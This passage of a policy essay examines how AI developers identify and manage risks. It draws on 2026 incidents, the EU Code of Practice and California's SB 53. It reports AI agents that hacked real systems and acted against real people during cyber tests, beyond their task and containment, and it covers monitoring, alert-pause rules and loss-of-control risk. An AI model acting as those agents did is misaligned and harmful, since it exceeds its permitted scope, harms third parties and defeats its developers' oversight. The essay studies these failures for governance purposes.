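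By 27 June, though, OpenAI's staff could already see the hazard, so the company no longer needed a method to find it. The staff misjudged how serious it was, and no rule required them to stop the test while they found out.

Other organisations had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Specialists at four organisations failed to contain their tests, so a second internal team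 at OpenAI might well have missed the same hazard. An engineer from a virus laboratory might have been more useful, because they are used to treating a sample as dangerous while testing it.

### Finding, weighing and acting

| Case | Had the company found the risk? | How did it weigh the signs? | Did anyone have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, but it had no test for it | It trusted good scores over testers' doubts | No, behaviour problems did not block a launch |
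| Character.AI | Partly; it had rules about self-harm content | Not publicly known | No published threshold |
| Hugging Face | Partly; it tracked hacking ability but had no entry for harm from the test itself | Staff judged that an alert did not justify stopping | No, staff could let the test run |

These risks were all at least partly familiar to the people involved, so short lists of risks were not the main cause of the incidents. Better identification would still have helped by turning a general worry into a specific scenario. For example, staff who read "cyberattacks" on a list would measure how well a model can hack, but they would check the test environment first if the entry were "a model attacks a real company during our test."

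Three cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. Journalists and investigators look for missed warnings, and in a large company they will usually find some. There is also no comparable record of the harms that companies identified early and prevented.

### Hindsight and the length of the list

After an incident, it is easy to find an entry in a risk list that covers it. The MIT repository's category "Overreliance and unsafe use" fits both the GPT-4o update and the companion chatbots, but it is too broad to have led OpenAI to test the April update for flattery. A list detailed enough to be useful for every later incident might have thousands of entries, too many for anyone to read before a launch.

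The amount of work depends on what the company does with each risk it lists. Suppose it has 300 candidate risks and spends two working days testing for each before a release. That takes 600 days of work, or 30 specialists for four weeks. If it instead spends two days on each of ten risks and runs an automated check on the other 290, with ten minutes of human attention for each, it needs about 26 days of work. The quick checks will miss some problems, but a simple measure of how often a model agrees with false statements might have made OpenAI look again at the GPT-4o update.

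Warnings raise the same problem, because most alerts turn out to be harmless. OpenAI changed its rule for them in August 2026 and now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default for such alerts, which it was not during the test on 27 June.

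A company can judge a rule that halts a run when staff don't clear a serious alert in time, without relying on hindsight, by estimating how much work false alarms would interrupt. Suppose there are 200 serious alerts a year and staff clear 190 of them in time. If the other ten each halt one run for a day, the company loses ten days of work on single runs. By comparison, OpenAI lost two weeks of training on its latest models after the incident. With 20 alerts a day, the rule would probably fail because tired staff would start clearing them out of habit.

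### Safety documentation for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models can behave in new ways at each new level of ability.

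According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), OpenAI's guidelines require a document explaining how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The senior leaders who review the case include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically.

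These rules address several of the failures in the Hugging Face incident. The dissent report gives someone the job of looking for missing hazards, and the automatic pause now stops a run when an alert goes unanswered. Senior leaders are directly responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in their performance reviews. The company also promises to publish its findings after serious incidents, which would give other developers better information for their own hazard searches.

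However, the main document leaves a gap because it covers training runs, and the Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring and record-keeping rules apply to evaluations too, but a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off should have its own written argument for why it is safe to run.

The dissent report also depends on people feeling free to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI dismissed all three from its safety staff. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the safety cases programme, and the other two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the author of a dissent report may leave out the most important objection.

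### Frameworks built around release

On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute hopes to help developers agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards, and said it did not want to impose requirements on them.

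Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, which is a problem for any framework in which a company tests a finished model and then decides whether to release it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. They argue that rules written for external release may not cover the risks of that period.

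A company also has to choose the containment for a test before it knows how dangerous the model is. If the model is dangerous enough to need strong containment, the test is already risky. The company could assume that each new model is one level more capable than the last one it measured, and relax the precautions if the results are reassuring. This would delay many tests of harmless models by a few days and use some extra computing time, but underestimating a dangerous model could harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

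In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards separately for research, internal use and outside release. Risk identification would have to follow the same stages, because the hazards differ. The main concern may be a model escaping its test environment during research, and harm to a lonely teenager who uses it after release.

The e-mail agent's developer faces a small version of the same problem. It stages frauds with a new model to measure how well its controls work. If it connects that model to a live e-mail account, the agent might write to real suppliers and collect real money weeks before the launch decision. Helen Marsh should therefore review the fraud entry before the first test and check that the agent can write only to addresses the developer controls.

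## What laws and codes require

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company that ignored its own faced little consequence beyond embarrassment. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks specific to such models that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

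The EU's code of practice addresses the gaps in companies' frameworks with fairly detailed rules on searching for risks and assigning responsibility. California leaves nearly all of that to the company, but can fine it for breaking the rules it sets for itself.

### Compiling and screening risks under the EU Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the AI Act's general duties into specific steps. Independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. According to its objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

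The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on severe risks. A signatory first lists the risks its model could pose, based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The examples go well beyond what most companies' frameworks cover, and include risks to public mental health and economic security, as well as concentration of power. The signatory has to consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and wider evidence, which can come from research, incident databases, expert interviews or public surveys.

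The company then screens the list for systemic risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. It also considers factors such as how fast the harm would happen and whether anyone could reverse it. It must look at the model's tendencies, tools, number of users and level of human oversight as well as its capabilities, so the assessment would distinguish between the two hospital groups that gave the same model different powers.

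If the e-mail agent's developer had signed, it would put large-scale fraud on its initial list as a risk to economic security. It would have reason to treat the risk as systemic, because the risk grows with the number of users and a few criminals could harm thousands of people. But if older, cheaper models could write the same messages, the developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and drop it.

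A company can't drop four risks, whatever its screening finds: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The chapter also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, a practice on which no company scored above 10% in SaferAI's study. However, this testing is part of analysing a risk the company has already identified. It might reveal a new way for a model to help hackers, but a company could meet the requirement without looking for new categories of danger.

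Before it puts a model on the market, the company must describe its search for risks in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must justify its final list, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to list the candidates it rejected. It must also keep track of key decisions and give the office evidence on request. The public may see much less, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI's public account of its search is thin, but it may have told the office more.

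### Scenarios, tiers and responsibility

For each risk on the final list, a signatory has to write risk scenarios, build a risk model from them, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate", so a company could write one short paragraph per risk until the AI Office objects.

The company must then set criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, usually as risk tiers based on capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or its safeguards fail. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

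The Code lets a company use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four mandatory risks. Manipulation is one of those four, and OpenAI's framework sets no tiers for it. The framework therefore appears to fall short of the Code, although OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published, or may argue that it meets the Act's requirements in another way.

The Code does not require a numerical risk tolerance. A company can estimate a risk as "moderate" and describe how it decided that moderate is acceptable. It must justify its criteria, and the AI Office can challenge them, but two companies could still accept very different probabilities of the same catastrophe.

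The rules on responsibility are stricter, and closely follow the three lines model. A company meets them if it makes the following arrangements:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates, and pass parts of that responsibility down to their managers.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process. This person can't also run research or product development.
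- An internal audit function or its equivalent checks that the system is adequate.

Few company frameworks describe an executive risk officer, so many companies would have had to create the post or describe it for the first time. But the Code assigns ownership by research field or product and doesn't require a separate owner for each risk. If five products carry the same biological risk, five managers could each own part of it without anyone monitoring the total.

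### Signatories and the AI Office's powers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter could meaningfully improve safety if companies widely adopted the Code. Most leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to show by other means that it complies.

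The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year, until its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report, that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

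Whether the office can use these powers well depends partly on its staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. They also assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold for these rules.

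On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The five-day deadline seems to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. But the deadline runs from the day a company realises its model was involved, so a company that monitors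 its models badly gets more time to report. OpenAI took at least a week to realise its model was involved.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before.

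California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects on which a company must describe its approach, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance and the risks of using models internally. The list doesn't include searching for new kinds of risk. A company must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which could bring in methods such as hazard analysis, but the law doesn't specify which standards to adopt or how much of them.

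The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
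- evade the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude a lot. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, a person would be supervising the model, so the attack would appear not to meet the second condition. Manipulation isn't on the list. The e-mail agent's frauds would be too small to qualify, because they are separate incidents that each cost about $1 million.

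Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries cover a period that rules about releases tend to miss, but they are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual report on incidents.

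SB 53's whistleblower rules fill a gap in Anthropic's own procedure, which covers breaches of its policy. The law also protects employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. Employees can report the danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

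However, these protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in sales who noticed a dangerous exemption would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about the company's framework, and breaking the framework. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, so California would have to prove at least 300 violations to reach the same sum.

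New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's law is stricter in some respects. Under the version Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed in December 2025, companies must report an incident within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

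### What each regime requires

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company search for new risks? | Yes, through a structured process that starts from five broad types of risk | No |
| Must it state a risk tolerance? | Partly; it must set and justify acceptance criteria, but needs no probability | No; it must describe its capability thresholds |
| Must it name who is responsible? | It must assign defined roles, but not an owner for each risk | No; it must describe its governance practices |

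Aviation regulators limit how probable a given level of harm can be, but neither regime requires such a limit. SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, which also appear in OpenAI's framework, are not paired with a maximum acceptable probability.

### Why vague promises are safer

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose two companies use classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. In its framework, Company A promises that its classifiers will stop at least 95% of test attacks and that the company will suspend access within a day if they don't, while Company B promises "appropriate safeguards".

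Tests then show that A's classifiers stop 93% of attacks, and A takes a week to fix them. A has broken its framework and could face a fine. If B's classifiers stopped only 60%, B could still argue that it had kept its promise. B would put the public in much more danger, but A would have the legal problem, and its lawyers would probably advise it to copy B's wording.

The fine is a small part of companies' incentive to write vaguely, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A clear breach can also attract investigators, private lawsuits and bad publicity. SB 53 gives companies another reason to be vague, but some already were. xAI softened several of its commitments in August 2025, a month before California enacted the law.

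The law does, however, require a company to publish a framework that complies with it, so the attorney general could argue that "appropriate safeguards" falls short because it doesn't describe an approach to anything. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could no longer remove a threshold without explanation, as xAI did. But this rule does little about frameworks that were vague from the start.

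California can still improve the incentive. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail expected in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The report supports the law's basic approach, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, so some readers may discount that support. But the approach depends on detail, because an official can't verify that a safeguard is "appropriate" in the way they can verify that it stops 95% of attacks.

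California could expect companies to specify, for every threshold, the test and the result that would trigger it. The attorney general could also be much more lenient with a company that misses its own strict target, reports this promptly and fixes the problem than with one that hides a failure. The law already ties the size of a fine to the severity of the violation, so this leniency might not need new legislation.

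The EU Code's requirement that companies set measurable tiers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The word "appropriate" also appears throughout the Code, and a company can choose a tier so high that its models won't reach it for years.

### Duties that don't depend on a company's wording

SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in isn't known to have caused any of these. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed, called SB 53's narrower approach a mistake.

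California has taken legal action against OpenAI anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also calls the company a public nuisance in the suit, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

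A court may reject these allegations. But public nuisance is a general legal claim about harm or danger to the community, so a company can't avoid it by writing a vaguer framework. The drawback is that developers won't know the standard until a judge rules, possibly years after the conduct.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to settle more of these questions in advance, and argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. It also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security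 Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Under both EU and California rules, each company still decides how much danger the public should bear. An official risk tolerance would fix this, but ministers would find it hard to write because they would have to state publicly what chance of a mass-casualty attack they consider acceptable. Companies have also avoided stating this.
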